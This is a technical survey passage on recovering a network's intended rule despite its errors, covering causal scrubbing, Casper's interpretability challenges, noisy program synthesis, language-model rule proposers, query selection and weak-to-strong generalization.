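An explanation of how a network works can be plausible but wrong. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* is a method for testing such explanations. An explanation must specify which parts of the network matter and what each part represents, so it implies that certain activations can be swapped between inputs without changing the network's behaviour.

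Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about how a network works by making all the activation swaps that the hypothesis allows, with replacements chosen at random, and measuring how much of the network's behaviour is preserved. Suppose a network receives three numbers and decides whether the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that part A checks the first number, part B checks the second, part D combines the two results, and part C is irrelevant. The inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) both start with a number above 3, so swapping A's activations between them should not change the network's output. C's activation can be replaced with its activation on any input.

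An older test sets the activations of part of the network to zero. This can mislead, because those activations may never be zero in normal operation, and the network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the hypothesis. Replacing them with activations from another input avoids this problem while still removing the information about the current input.

Redwood Research acknowledges that the test cannot rule out every wrong hypothesis. It checks only whether a part of the network treats the same inputs as equivalent as it would under the hypothesis. Like fidelity, it compares an explanation only with f̂, so an explanation that correctly describes a flawed shortcut in f̂ passes.

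### An image network with a secret rule

In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper looks back on two contests he ran in 2023. He wrote two secret labelling programs, trained a network on each, and asked people to find the programs by studying the networks. Both networks made errors, which he considered realistic. He complained that interpretability researchers usually choose problems they expect to be able to solve. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn won both contests.

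The first network sorted handwritten digits from the MNIST collection into two classes with 95.6% test accuracy. Contestants had the images but not the true labels. Their hints included that one sentence could describe the rule and that a certain image of a handwritten 1 might be helpful.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn began with the last hidden layer, which has 200 neurons. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot each image's activations in two dimensions. The points formed a V, with images that the network put in class 0 near the corner and images it put in class 1 along the two arms. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn then generated the images that would activate each neuron most strongly. Many looked like a 1, and many others like a 1 with light and dark reversed.

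When they added the clue image to the plot, it was the farthest point along one arm. The farthest image on the other arm was a 0, which led nowhere, but the negative of the clue matched that arm's direction. The network therefore seemed to measure how much an image resembled the clue or its negative. The solvers tried several measures of similarity, looking for one that separated the network's labels cleanly and tracked an image's position on the V. The best was

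S = Σx(t − ½)

where x is a pixel of the image, t is the same pixel of the clue, and the sum runs over all pixels. Their rule assigns class 0 if S is between −17,305 and −7,762 and class 1 otherwise. It agreed with the network on 96.2% of images.

The program Casper had written uses the L1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. An image is in class 1 if its distance from the clue is small or large, and in class 0 if the distance is medium. Neither he nor the solvers spell out how this relates to the dot product S, but the connection is easy to derive. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1, and suppose that every pixel of the template t is either 0 or 1. Where t = 0, |x − t| is x, and where t = 1, it is 1 − x. Both cases equal t − 2x(t − ½), so summing over the pixels gives

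Σ|x − t| = Σt − 2Σx(t − ½)

For a black-and-white template, the L1 distance is a constant minus 2S, because Σt is the same for every image. A medium distance therefore means a medium S, and the two rules coincide. If the template has grey pixels, the L1 distance and this expression differ at each pixel by 2 · min(x, t) · (1 − max(x, t)), which is zero unless both the image and the template are grey there. Handwritten digits have some grey edges, so in practice the rules are close but not identical.

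The solvers' thresholds are too large for pixel values between 0 and 1, so the images presumably used values from 0 to 255. After division by 255, the thresholds are about −67.9 and −30.4. The rule therefore assigns class 0 to images whose L1 distance exceeds Σt by about 61 to 136. These limits came from the network's labels, so some of the network's errors may have shifted them.

The match between the formulas is better evidence that the recovered rule is right than its 96.2% agreement with the network, which would not have been enough on its own. If the network is wrong on 4.4% of images and the rule disagrees with the network on 3.8%, then by the triangle inequality the rule could differ from the intended one on anywhere from 0.6% to 8.2% of images. Casper also confirmed that the solution was correct.

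Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also tested their account of the mechanism. They had classified 48 neurons as detectors of the clue, 31 as detectors of its negative, and 121 as unused. Setting neurons to zero gave misleading results, because the negative-detectors are normally below zero and raising them to zero pushed almost every image into class 1. They instead set each neuron to its lowest observed value. For images resembling the negative, switching off the negative-detectors reduced performance to chance, while switching off the clue-detectors had barely any effect. For images resembling the clue, the effects were reversed. In the causal scrubbing test, 93–94% of the network's labels stayed the same after the swaps.

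The clue supplied the whole template, which is most of the information in the rule. Casper regrets including it because one person used it to find the rule just by experimenting with the network's answers. He is confident that Heimersheim and Hobbhahn would have succeeded without it. That is plausible, because the rule depends on each image through a single weighted sum, and an analyst could try to estimate the weights from the network's activations. But the neurons revealed only rough versions of the template.

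### A transformer that learned an arbitrary program

In the second challenge, a one-layer transformer received two integers, x and y, each from 0 to 112, and answered 0 or 1. It trained on half of the 12,769 pairs and scored 97.3% on the other half. The program behind the labels, which Casper published afterwards, keeps a running score z that starts at 0:

1. If x² < 200√y, add 3.
2. If y² < 600√x, subtract 2.
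3. Round x^1.5 down to a whole number, divide by 8, and add the remainder minus 5.
4. If y < 133 − x and z is below −3, add 5.5.
5. Answer 0 if z is negative and 1 otherwise.

Step 3 makes neighbouring values of x behave quite differently, as these three rows show.

| x | Remainder in step 3 | Answer as y goes from 0 to 112 |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | 3 | 1 up to 57, then 0 up to 61, then 1 |
| 40 | 4 | 0 up to 64, then 1 |
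| 41 | 6 | 0 up to 61, then 1 |

The program's answers, plotted on a 113 × 113 grid, form irregular horizontal bars that end at two curves and a sloping line. The network had learned the bars well and was right on 98.6% of all pairs, with its mistakes near the curved boundaries.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn first replaced the network's attention, which normally varies with the input, with its average. The network gave the same answer as before for 92.9% of pairs. In this simplified network, the last position receives the sum of a vector that depends on x and a vector that depends on y. The network's answer depends mostly on two directions in that space. Each direction gives a score of the form a(x) + b(y), and the network answers 1 only if both scores pass their thresholds.

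The network had in effect stored four lists of numbers, one for x and one for y in each of the two directions. These lists alone reproduced 91.5% of the full network's answers. When the solvers measured those directions in the full network, with its attention restored, they could predict 97.4% of its answers. In a causal scrubbing test, about 94% of the labels stayed the same.

The solvers found no trace of the square roots or the division by 8. They concluded that the network had mostly memorized its training pairs in compressed form and filled in the rest by interpolation, so the program could not be read from the weights. Casper accepted this conclusion but declared the challenge solved "with an asterisk", because the task had been to find the program.

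The form of the program helps explain why the network had no need for it. All three inequalities can be rewritten as limits on y:

- y > x⁴/40,000
- y < √(600√x)
- y < 133 − x

For any given x, the program's answer therefore changes only at certain values of y. A network that stores these cutoffs for each x can match every label without computing any of the powers.

This does not quite prove that the program is unrecoverable. An analyst could read the approximate cutoffs from the network's answers and fit curves to them. Symbolic regression might well find 133 − x, and perhaps the two curves. The remainder in step 3 would be much harder to find, because it appears only as an irregular sequence of row types and the network has no rows beyond x = 112 on which to test a guess. A formula for the remainder is probably shorter than a list of 113 row types, so a simplicity prior would favour it,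 but a search would first have to generate that formula.

### Weights built from the true program

In *Embedding and Transformer Synthesis*, Goldstein (2023) calculated the weights of a one-layer transformer instead of training them, and the transformer's answers matched the true labels on every (x, y) pair. The method stores a cutoff for each x. For x = 40, the answer changes between y = 64 and y = 65, so the cutoff is 64.5. The transformer subtracts the cutoff from y and answers 1 if the result is positive. Values of x for which the answer changes twice need two cutoffs, and the weights determine which one takes priority.

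Goldstein calculated these cutoffs from the program Casper had already published. The construction therefore shows that a one-layer transformer can represent the intended rule exactly, but not that anyone could have recovered the rule from the trained network. An analyst without the program would have had only the network's cutoffs, which were wrong near the curves.

Goldstein proposes that these errors occur because the trained network stores a cutoff for each x but represents y imprecisely, so it misjudges pairs close to a cutoff. Rows with a single answer don't depend on y, so they would be unaffected. When he added noise to the representation of y in the constructed transformer, errors again appeared near the boundaries, but their pattern only partly matched the trained network's. Consistent with his explanation, a linear readout of the trained network's state after attention recovered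 x for every pair but y for only 78%, and the network made no mistakes on rows with a single answer.

Other evidence counts against a close match between the two transformers. A linear readout at the same stage predicted 85.2% of the trained network's answers but only 75.5% of the constructed network's. A change to the construction raised the constructed network's figure to 84.0%. Goldstein became slightly less confident in the hypothesis.

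### Interpolation or programs

Casper concludes that the transformer in the second challenge labelled points by interpolating from nearby ones, and this became evidence in a dispute about what neural networks learn in general. He thinks researchers have created the impression that networks learn programs "deep down" by choosing convenient examples. In support, he cites the slow progress of interpretability on realistic models and the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes very wide networks as predicting from similarity to their training examples. If most networks interpolate, someone could understand a model thoroughly and still learn little about the domain it was trained on.

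The essay *Deep learning as program synthesis* argues, to the contrary, that training works because it finds simple procedures built from reusable parts, much as an ideal learner would search for the shortest program that explains the data. Its main example is a small transformer trained on about 30% of the possible pairs to add two numbers modulo 113. The network soon memorizes these pairs but does no better than chance on the others. After much more training, its accuracy on unseen pairs rises abruptly to nearly 100%.

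At about the same time, a regular structure appears in the weights. The network represents each number a as a position on a circle, by means of cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w is 2π/113 times a whole number k. It does this for several values of k. Its middle layers combine the two inputs with identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and each possible answer c then receives a score that adds up cos(w(a + b − c)) over the different k. For the right answer, every term equals 1.

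Several values of k are necessary because a single value may not clearly separate neighbouring answers. If c is too large by 1, the term for k = 1 is still 0.998, but the term for k = 30 is about −0.10. In experiments that Redwood Research cites, removing the frequencies that the network uses greatly increased its error, while removing others had no effect. An analyst who found this structure could state the intended rule, which also covers pairs that were not in the network's training data.

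By then the network makes almost no errors, so little is left to correct. The unregularized networks that Doshi and colleagues trained on partly random labels are a better test of recovery, because they probably contained a general method for addition alongside the memorized errors. If so, one could separate the method from the errors by reading the weights, but not by fitting only the network's answers on the training pairs.

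*Deep learning as program synthesis* also cites image classifiers, including one in which a neuron that responds to dog heads receives strong input from neurons that respond to eyes, snouts, fur and tongues. The essay presents its thesis as a hypothesis and acknowledges that such examples do not show that networks always learn this way.

Modular addition and the second challenge are comparable because both use a one-layer or similarly small transformer and a 113 × 113 table of answers. Addition has a regular structure that holds for every pair and that cosines express compactly. Casper's program has thresholds and an irregular remainder, for which a list of cutoffs is a natural substitute. Training time could also matter, since the addition network looked like a pure memorizer until late in training. Longer training might have made the other network's cutoffs more precise, but it seems unlikely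 to have made the network compute x^1.5.

If Goldstein is right about the cutoffs, the disagreement over that network is partly about words. A table of row patterns and cutoffs is a coherent algorithm, even if the network learned where to put the cutoffs by interpolating. For recovering the intended rule, it matters more that this algorithm is not the one that produced the labels. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that each side is right about some networks, since short programs reproduced most of the models that worked on longer inputs and none of those that didn't. A short program inside a network can also be the wrong one, as with the model that learned to count brackets instead of checking how they nest.

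Evidence from language-model arithmetic does not settle the dispute either. Tan and colleagues fitted formulas to Llama's arithmetic, but these describe only the model's answers. They cannot show whether it computes a sum by a general procedure or by combining many narrower patterns that usually give the same answer.

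## Proposing candidate rules and testing them

An analyst who cannot read a model's weights can still collect its answers and look for a rule that explains most of them. A person or a program proposes candidate rules, and a test scores each candidate against the answers. Since the model makes mistakes, the test has to allow some disagreement.

### Program synthesis from faulty examples

Program synthesis means constructing a program automatically, in this case from a list of inputs and outputs. Most synthesizers look for a program that reproduces every example, so a single wrong example can exclude the intended program. Handa and Rinard (2020), in *Inductive Program Synthesis over Noisy Data*, let the program miss some examples and minimize

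L(p, D) + λ · C(p)

where the loss L measures how badly program p fits the data D, C(p) is the program's size, and λ is the price of each unit of size. The size penalty plays the same part as rule length in the two-part code, but the analyst sets its weight by hand. To make the search manageable, the synthesizer groups programs that give identical outputs on all the inputs in the data. Programs in the same group have the same loss, so only the smallest one in each group can win.

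The choice of loss can change which program scores best. Suppose the intended program returns a person's surname, and the three examples are Ada Byron → yron, Alan Turing → Tring and Carl Gauss → Gass. Each output is missing one letter. If the loss counts wrong outputs, the surname program has a loss of 3, while a program that always returns "yron" has a loss of 2. A better loss for this data assigns 1 to a single missing letter and infinity to any other difference. The surname program then has a loss of 3, and the constant program has an infinite loss.

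Handa and Rinard tested this on 16 string problems by deleting one character from each output and counting how many intact examples the synthesizer needed. With the deletion loss, it needed none. With a general edit distance, which counts inserted, deleted, substituted and swapped characters, it needed none on eight problems, two on seven and three on one. These results depend on the corrupted outputs still being partly right. If a learner gives only yes-or-no answers, a wrong answer can't be partly right, so the analyst can only count disagreements.

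Handa and Rinard (2021), in *Program Synthesis Over Noisy Data with Guarantees*, gave conditions under which the synthesizer becomes almost certain to find the hidden program as the data grow. The set of programs must be finite, the inputs must eventually separate every pair of programs, and the noise must leave enough information to tell them apart. Suppose one program puts "a" in front of a string, another puts "b" there, and the noise always deletes the first character. Both programs then produce the same data, so more examples don't help. If the programs instead add "aa" and "bb" to some inputs, one added letter survives, and those inputs distinguish the programs. The best loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the noise would turn the program's output into the observed one. A loss that matches the noise badly can prevent the synthesizer from finding the program even when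 the data contain enough information.

In this theory, the noise depends on the correct outputs but not on the inputs. A trained network's errors usually depend on the input as well. For example, the learner that gets every string beginning with 10110 wrong gives the right answer on other strings with the same correct label, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

*Active Learning for Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (2025) describes a more cautious approach, in which a network gives a set of possible labels for each input instead of a single label. The method is guaranteed to find the intended program if every set contains the right label. The guarantee would no longer hold if the network made a confident mistake and left the right label out of a set.

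Methods that tolerate errors can also be less accurate when the labels contain none. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) compares a decision tree with a neural network trained in advance to infer logical rules. On clean labels, the tree scored 100% and the network 92.3%. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, the tree fell to 69.9%, about the same as copying every label, while the network scored 87.4%. The network was more accurate than the tree once more than about 15% of the labels were wrong.

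### Language models as proposers

Conventional synthesizers search a small programming language designed for the task. A language model can instead propose rules in English or Python. *Hypothesis Search* (2023) asks a model for several rules in words, has it turn each into programs, and runs the programs on the examples. *Phenomenal Yet Puzzling* (2023) adds a loop in which the model revises the best rule so far. In its experiments, language models were very good at proposing rules, and did well overall when a separate interpreter applied each rule exactly and filtered out the bad ones.

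A filter that demands a perfect match would often discard f*. If the learner is wrong on 5% of inputs, ten examples include at least one wrong answer 40% of the time. *Patterns Over Principles* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps the rule that matches the most examples. The method asks a model for one rule based on all the examples and several more based on random subsets. It then shows the model where the best rule fails, asks for a revision, and keeps the revision only if it matches more examples. The subsets help because some of them contain no errors. A random five of ten examples will exclude a single wrong one half the time, but will exclude three wrong ones only one time in 12.

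The table shows how often three models found the right rule for transforming a list of numbers when they had to answer without reasoning or revision. Each task had ten examples.

| Model | No wrong examples | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 31.3% | 28.4% | 23.5% | 19.7% |
| GPT-4o | 39.9% | 36.9% | 31.9% | 26.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 43.1% | 40.8% | 35.3% | 30.5% |

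When 10% of the examples were wrong, the subset method raised GPT-4o's score to 57.2% and DeepSeek-V3's to 64.8%. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, scored 68.4%, down from 76.0% on clean examples. These models are old, and current ones would probably score higher.

A model's average score can stay the same while its results on individual tasks change. On a cipher that reverses the alphabet, DeepSeek-R1 solved 65 of 100 tasks when all the examples were correct and 65 when one was wrong. But it solved 15 tasks only with the clean data and another 15 only with the noisy data. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs. An analyst with a single data set should still repeat the extraction before trusting the answer.

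In one group of tasks, the intended rule was addition in base 7, 8 or 9, and the wrong examples were correct sums in base 10. DeepSeek-V3 with the subset method still found the intended rule in 94–96% of tasks. The base-10 sums were placed among the examples with no pattern, so no short clause could specify when to switch to base 10. GPT-4o found the intended rule in only 5% of base-7 tasks and 19% of base-9 tasks, often mistaking both bases for base 8, and testing can't select a rule that the model never proposes.

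In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code*, Piriyakulkij, Acquaviva and colleagues (2026) replaced the count of matches with probabilities. In their version for categories of numbers, each extra word in a rule divides its prior probability by about 2.7. They initially assumed that 1% of examples are mislabelled, which makes a rule 99 times less probable for each example it misses. Suppose the examples are 30, 33, 24, 21, 36, 31 and 39. "Multiples of three" misses 31. Adding "and also 31" lengthens the rule by three words, which divides its prior probability by only about 20, so the longer rule is more probable. If the assumed error rate were 10%, missing 31 would make the shorter rule only 9 times less probable, and it would be the more probable of the two. The analyst's estimate of the learner's error rate therefore determines whether an exception becomes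 part of the rule.

People who see the numbers in this order tend to settle on multiples of three and ignore 31. If 31 comes second, they tend to settle on numbers around 30 and keep that idea even when later examples point to multiples of three. Piriyakulkij and colleagues' model, which updates its candidates one example at a time, reproduces this effect. This sensitivity to order makes it a good model of people but is a weakness in recovery, where the order of the examples usually carries no information about f*. Running the procedure on several orderings is an easy way to check for the effect.

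### Agents that investigate a function

A language model can also choose the inputs itself. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions that an agent can query but not inspect. Of the 1,000 numerical functions, 15% have random noise added to their outputs, 15% return near-constant values on part of their range, and 15% are small neural networks trained to approximate a formula. Other functions transform strings, score how closely a word relates to a hidden concept, or look up facts such as a country's capital.

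Finally, the agent writes a description of the function, and for numeric and string functions it also writes code. Numerical code passes if its normalized squared error is below 0.1. To score a description, a separate model uses it to pick the function's real behaviour out of three options, so guessing scores 0.33.

| Functions | What is scored | Llama-2-70b | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
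| Numbers | Code | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| Strings | Code | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.23 |
| Strings | Description | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| Concepts | Description | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Concepts, with starting examples | Description | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Facts | Description | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Facts, with starting examples | Description | 0.46 | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Starting examples helped because the agents tended to try simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a concept like arachnology. Agents sometimes failed even with good data. For example, one function drops from 9.7 to 0.7, mostly between x = 5 and x = 8. GPT-4 queried every whole number from −50 to 50, and the results showed the drop, but it wrote code that placed the drop between −6 and 0. Testing the code on those results would have exposed the mistake.

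FIND measures how faithfully a description matches a function's actual behavior. If a function returns capitals for every country except those in South America, a good description has to mention the exception. Schwettmann and colleagues found that the agents could miss small corrupted regions, and they count this as a failure. For an analyst who wants f*, missing such a region would be a success if the corruption were the learner's error.

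Agents have since tackled longer programs. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) tested six open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 hidden Python functions. The agents started with up to ten examples and could see 30 in total. The best agent, based on Qwen2.5-32B, found a correct program for 29.9% of the functions when it chose its own queries and 41.5% when an algorithm chose them. The algorithm improved the results of five of the six models and worsened those of Ministral-8B.

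*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a similar result for a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which chose experiments to identify a kinetic mechanism from a list of candidates. The model was more accurate than two standard methods of planning experiments, but less accurate than a program that could simulate the candidates and pick the most informative experiment.

### Asking a model to state its own rule

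A model may be able to propose a rule for its own behaviour. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that only implied a piece of information, such as examples of an unnamed function, and then asked the models to state it. They could do so without writing out any reasoning, even in some cases where putting the training examples in the prompt had not worked. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5.

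Researchers do not yet seem to have tested whether a model's stated rule is more accurate than its answers. The test would require a model with a known error rate, and would compare both its answers and its stated rule with f* on new inputs. The stated rule could plausibly be more accurate if the errors are random. Suppose a model has learned 3x + 2 but answers incorrectly on 5% of inputs. A one-line definition is too short to include those random errors, so if the model outputs "3x + 2", the stated rule is correct even on the inputs that the model gets wrong.

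Systematic errors are less likely to disappear, because a model can state a coherent false rule as easily as a true one. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) reports that when language models were trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect answers, and the incorrect answers all followed one coherent false rule, training did not filter that rule out, whatever the model's size or architecture. Such a model might well state the false rule. It might also state a familiar rule that it does not follow, so the analyst should test its statement like any other candidate.

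### Choosing queries that separate the candidates

In 1960, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fit a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any increasing sequence. Many people guessed something narrower, such as numbers that rise by two, and tested only triples that fit their guess. Those triples also fit the real rule, so these people never learned that their guess was too narrow. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) is a version of this task with hidden rules about word meanings. Among 12 language models, those trained to reason generally did better, but none came close to the best possible play. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) describes another version, in which the model has to state its guess between tests so that researchers can see whether each test could prove the guess wrong.

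Queries are most useful where the candidates disagree. Suppose two yes-or-no rules differ on 2% of inputs. The probability that 50 random queries all miss that 2% is 0.98^50, or about 36%. Reducing this risk to 1% takes 228 random queries, of which only about five, on average, will fall where the rules differ.

The analyst can instead run both rules on many inputs, without using the learner, and then query the learner only where the rules disagree. If the learner errs independently on 10% of these inputs, 15 queries are enough. The majority supports the wrong rule only if at least eight answers are wrong, which happens about once in 30,000 attempts. Random querying would take about 750 queries to reach 15 inputs where the rules disagree.

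Chan and Cotterell's algorithm extends this to many candidates. It samples programs from a language model, groups those that agree on a fixed set of inputs, and weights each group by the probability that the language model gives its programs. It then queries the input whose answer should reduce the uncertainty about the right group the most, and it stops when one group has more than half the weight. If every answer is guaranteed to provide at least γ bits of information, the number of queries is at most

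(1/γ) · log₂(1/(2p)) + 1

where p is the starting weight of the group that contains f*, and the first term is rounded down. If p is 1 in 1,000 and each answer provides 0.7 bits, the limit is 13 queries. At 0.4 bits it is 23. In the experiments, the algorithm's queries guaranteed 0.70 to 0.99 bits on average, compared with 0.31 to 0.52 for queries chosen at random or for variety.

The algorithm assumes that every answer is right, and it permanently removes any program that contradicts one. If a learner erred independently on 5% of queries, the intended program would remain after 13 queries only about half the time. Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoid this by lowering a program's weight after a contradiction instead of removing it. The language models were also overconfident about which group was right, so the algorithm often stopped early with a wrong program.

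Targeted queries can only distinguish between rules already on the candidate list. In *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026), agents arranged objects into scenes to discover a hidden rule. Random scenes were more informative than those chosen by most of the agents that relied on their own hypotheses, apparently because those hypotheses were wrong. Mixing in some random queries is therefore sensible, because they can reveal that every candidate is wrong.

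### When the learner's errors lie where the candidates differ

The calculation for 15 queries assumed that the learner is usually right in the disputed region. Suppose instead that it is wrong on 60% of that region and right everywhere else. It is still right on 98.8% of all inputs, but a majority vote now tends to pick the wrong rule. The table shows how often this happens if the analyst draws the queries at random from the disputed region.

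| Learner's error rate in the disputed region | Wrong choice after 15 queries | Wrong choice after 151 queries |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.003% | Practically never |
| 40% | 21% | 0.6% |
| 60% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

More queries help only if the learner is right on most of the region. If its error rate there is above 50%, more queries make the analyst more certain of the wrong rule. A unanimous result doesn't prove that the learner is reliable there, because a learner that is wrong on the whole region also answers unanimously.

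*Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reports that a model working in one domain usually fails in a small number of repetitive ways. For instance, Qwen2.5-7B often used the same nonexistent operator when it wrote code in a language called MLIR.

The way the analyst finds candidates can make the problem worse. A candidate fitted closely to the learner's answers may differ from f* only where the learner is wrong. L\* produced such a candidate when it added states to account for "aca11" and similar strings. If the analyst compared this automaton with the simpler, correct one, most of the queries would be strings the learner gets wrong, and its answers would favour the automaton that copies its mistakes.

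Similar queries also provide less evidence than they seem to. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) describes this problem in an agent that tracks its progress through a task with an unreliable sensor. When the agent stays in one place, it keeps getting the same reading but counts each one as new evidence, so its confidence grows without justification. An analyst who asks about three nearly identical inputs can make the same mistake. If the learner errs on 10% of inputs, three answers that agree favour a rule by 729 to 1 when they are independent, but by only 9 to 1 when they all depend on the same quirk of the learner.

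The analyst then needs evidence other than the learner's answers in the disputed region, as with apparent exceptions to a rule. A few reliable training examples from that region could settle the matter, and self-correction can help if the rule satisfies a suitable equation.

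## Training a second learner on the first one's outputs

An analyst can also try to correct the first learner's mistakes by training a second learner (the student) on the answers of the first (the teacher). If the intended rule is easier for the student to represent than the teacher's mistakes are, the student may learn the rule with fewer of those mistakes. The student is usually another network, so anyone who wants an explicit rule still has to extract it, but if the training worked, they can extract it from a model with fewer errors.

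### Weak teachers and strong students

The best-known experiments of this kind come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI models more capable than themselves, and they used small language models in place of the people. For each task, they took three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small pretrained model on true labels, then use it to label new examples.
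2. Fine-tune a larger pretrained model on the small model's labels.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the larger model on true labels, which gives a ceiling for the student.

They scored the student by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (ceiling − teacher's accuracy)

The PGR is 0.5 if the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%. A student that matches its teacher has a PGR of 0.

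| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Choosing the best move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest teachers, above 0.4 for some pairs close in size |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 0.1, almost never above 0.2 |

In reward modelling, the student learns to predict which of several chatbot answers a person would prefer. Of the three tasks, this one is the closest to recovering a trainer's goal, and it had the poorest results. Burns and colleagues left the reason open.

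The language results may overstate how well a student can correct its teacher's errors, because the large models had probably seen similar questions and answers during pretraining. A student that already knows the right answers needs the teacher only to show it what the task is. The student would not have this advantage if the intended rule were an arbitrary program.

An experiment with images partly avoids this problem. The teacher was AlexNet, an early image classifier, and the students were linear classifiers built on networks pretrained without any labels. AlexNet was right on 56.6% of images. One student scored 60.7% against a ceiling of 63.7%, and a second, built on a stronger network, scored 64.2% against a ceiling of 74.9%. The first student had the higher PGR (0.58 versus 0.42) but the lower information gain (1.10 versus 1.21). The second student was therefore closer to the truth,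 and its PGR was lower only because PGR compares each student with its own ceiling.

### The misfit inequality

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved that under certain conditions

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit

where the misfit is the student's disagreement with the teacher. All three quantities are mean squared differences. The student must choose from a convex class of functions, which means that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. The class must contain the intended rule, and the student must find the function in it that is closest to the teacher. The teacher's errors can take any form.

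Suppose the intended rule is 2x, the inputs −1, 0 and 1 are equally common, and the student can learn any straight line. The teacher makes one mistake, answering 3 instead of 0 at x = 0. The least-squares fit to its answers is the line 2x + 1.

| Input | Intended rule | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

The teacher's mean squared error is 9/3 = 3. The misfit is (1 + 4 + 1)/3 = 2, and the student's mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 1)/3 = 1, which equals the teacher's error minus the misfit. The student is worse than the teacher on two of the three inputs, but its errors are small, and its mean squared error is a third of the teacher's.

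The result follows from Pythagoras' theorem. Each function can be represented as a point in space whose three coordinates are its outputs. The straight-line functions form a plane that contains the intended rule but not the teacher. The student is the point on that plane closest to the teacher, so the teacher, student and intended rule form a triangle with a right angle at the student. The squared distance from teacher to intended rule (9) is therefore the sum of the squared distances from teacher to student (6) and from student to intended rule (3). Dividing each by the number of inputs gives the errors above.

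If the class is convex but has edges, the angle at the student can be wider than a right angle, and the student then does better than the formula requires. The angle can't be narrower than a right angle, because a small step from the student towards the intended rule would then bring it closer to the teacher. Since the class is convex, that step would stay within it, so the student would not have been the closest function in the class to the teacher.

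These conditions let an analyst measure how much a student improved on its teacher without any true labels. Without them, an analyst who sees the two disagree cannot tell corrections from new mistakes, and the triangle inequality allows both. In the example, the teacher's and student's answers alone show that the student's error is at least 2 lower than the teacher's, so the teacher's error is at least 2. They don't show how much error the student still has.

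Charikar and colleagues found that the improvement was close to the misfit on synthetic data and on three data sets of molecular properties. On one of the molecular data sets, they trained students on eight different teachers and subtracted each misfit from the teacher's error. The teacher with the smallest difference, 0.90, also produced the best student, whose error was 1.07. The inequality says that a student's error should be no larger than this difference, but all eight students exceeded it by 0.04 to 0.17, probably because the samples were finite and the class contained the truth only approximately. They also prove a second version of the inequality with extra terms for both problems.

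Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extended the result to classification measured by cross-entropy, a loss that depends on the probability a model gives to each answer. For model classes that are not convex, they average several strong models and add an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows. These results don't carry over to plain error rates. On yes-or-no questions, a student's error rate falls below the teacher's by the full amount of their disagreement only if the student is right every time they disagree.

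### When disagreement makes the student worse

Charikar and colleagues also used the better model as the teacher and the worse one as the student. The misfit between the two then matched the student's loss of accuracy relative to the teacher, instead of a gain, because the student's class no longer contained a good approximation of the intended rule.

An analyst may be unable to tell which case applies. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) constructs two intended rules that are both compatible with the same teacher and the same student. The misfit is 1 under both rules, but the student's squared error is 3 lower than the teacher's under one and 1 higher under the other. More unlabeled inputs don't help, because each model gives the same answers under both rules, but a few true labels can. The number of labels needed to choose among several teachers depends on how many differences between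 the resulting students remain unresolved, which is always fewer than the number of teachers.

Their analysis also shows that a linear student inherits only the part of the teacher's error that its class can represent. In the straight-line example, the teacher's errors on the three inputs are 0, 3 and 0. These are the sum of a straight line (1, 1, 1) and a remainder that no straight line can follow (−1, 2, −1). The student copies the line and drops the remainder. If the teacher had added 1 to every answer, the student would have copied the whole error and the misfit would have been 0.

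Two equally accurate teachers can therefore produce students with very different errors. In one of Li and Cai's examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student's error depends on whether most of the teachers' error lies outside what the student can represent.

*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examines what stops a student from copying everything from its teacher. According to the paper, earlier theories relied on a student with more capacity than its teacher, stronger or different regularization, or early stopping. The paper studies a case with none of these, in which teacher and student use the same model class and the student trains to convergence. It examines the number of teacher-labeled inputs as another possible source of the student's gain.

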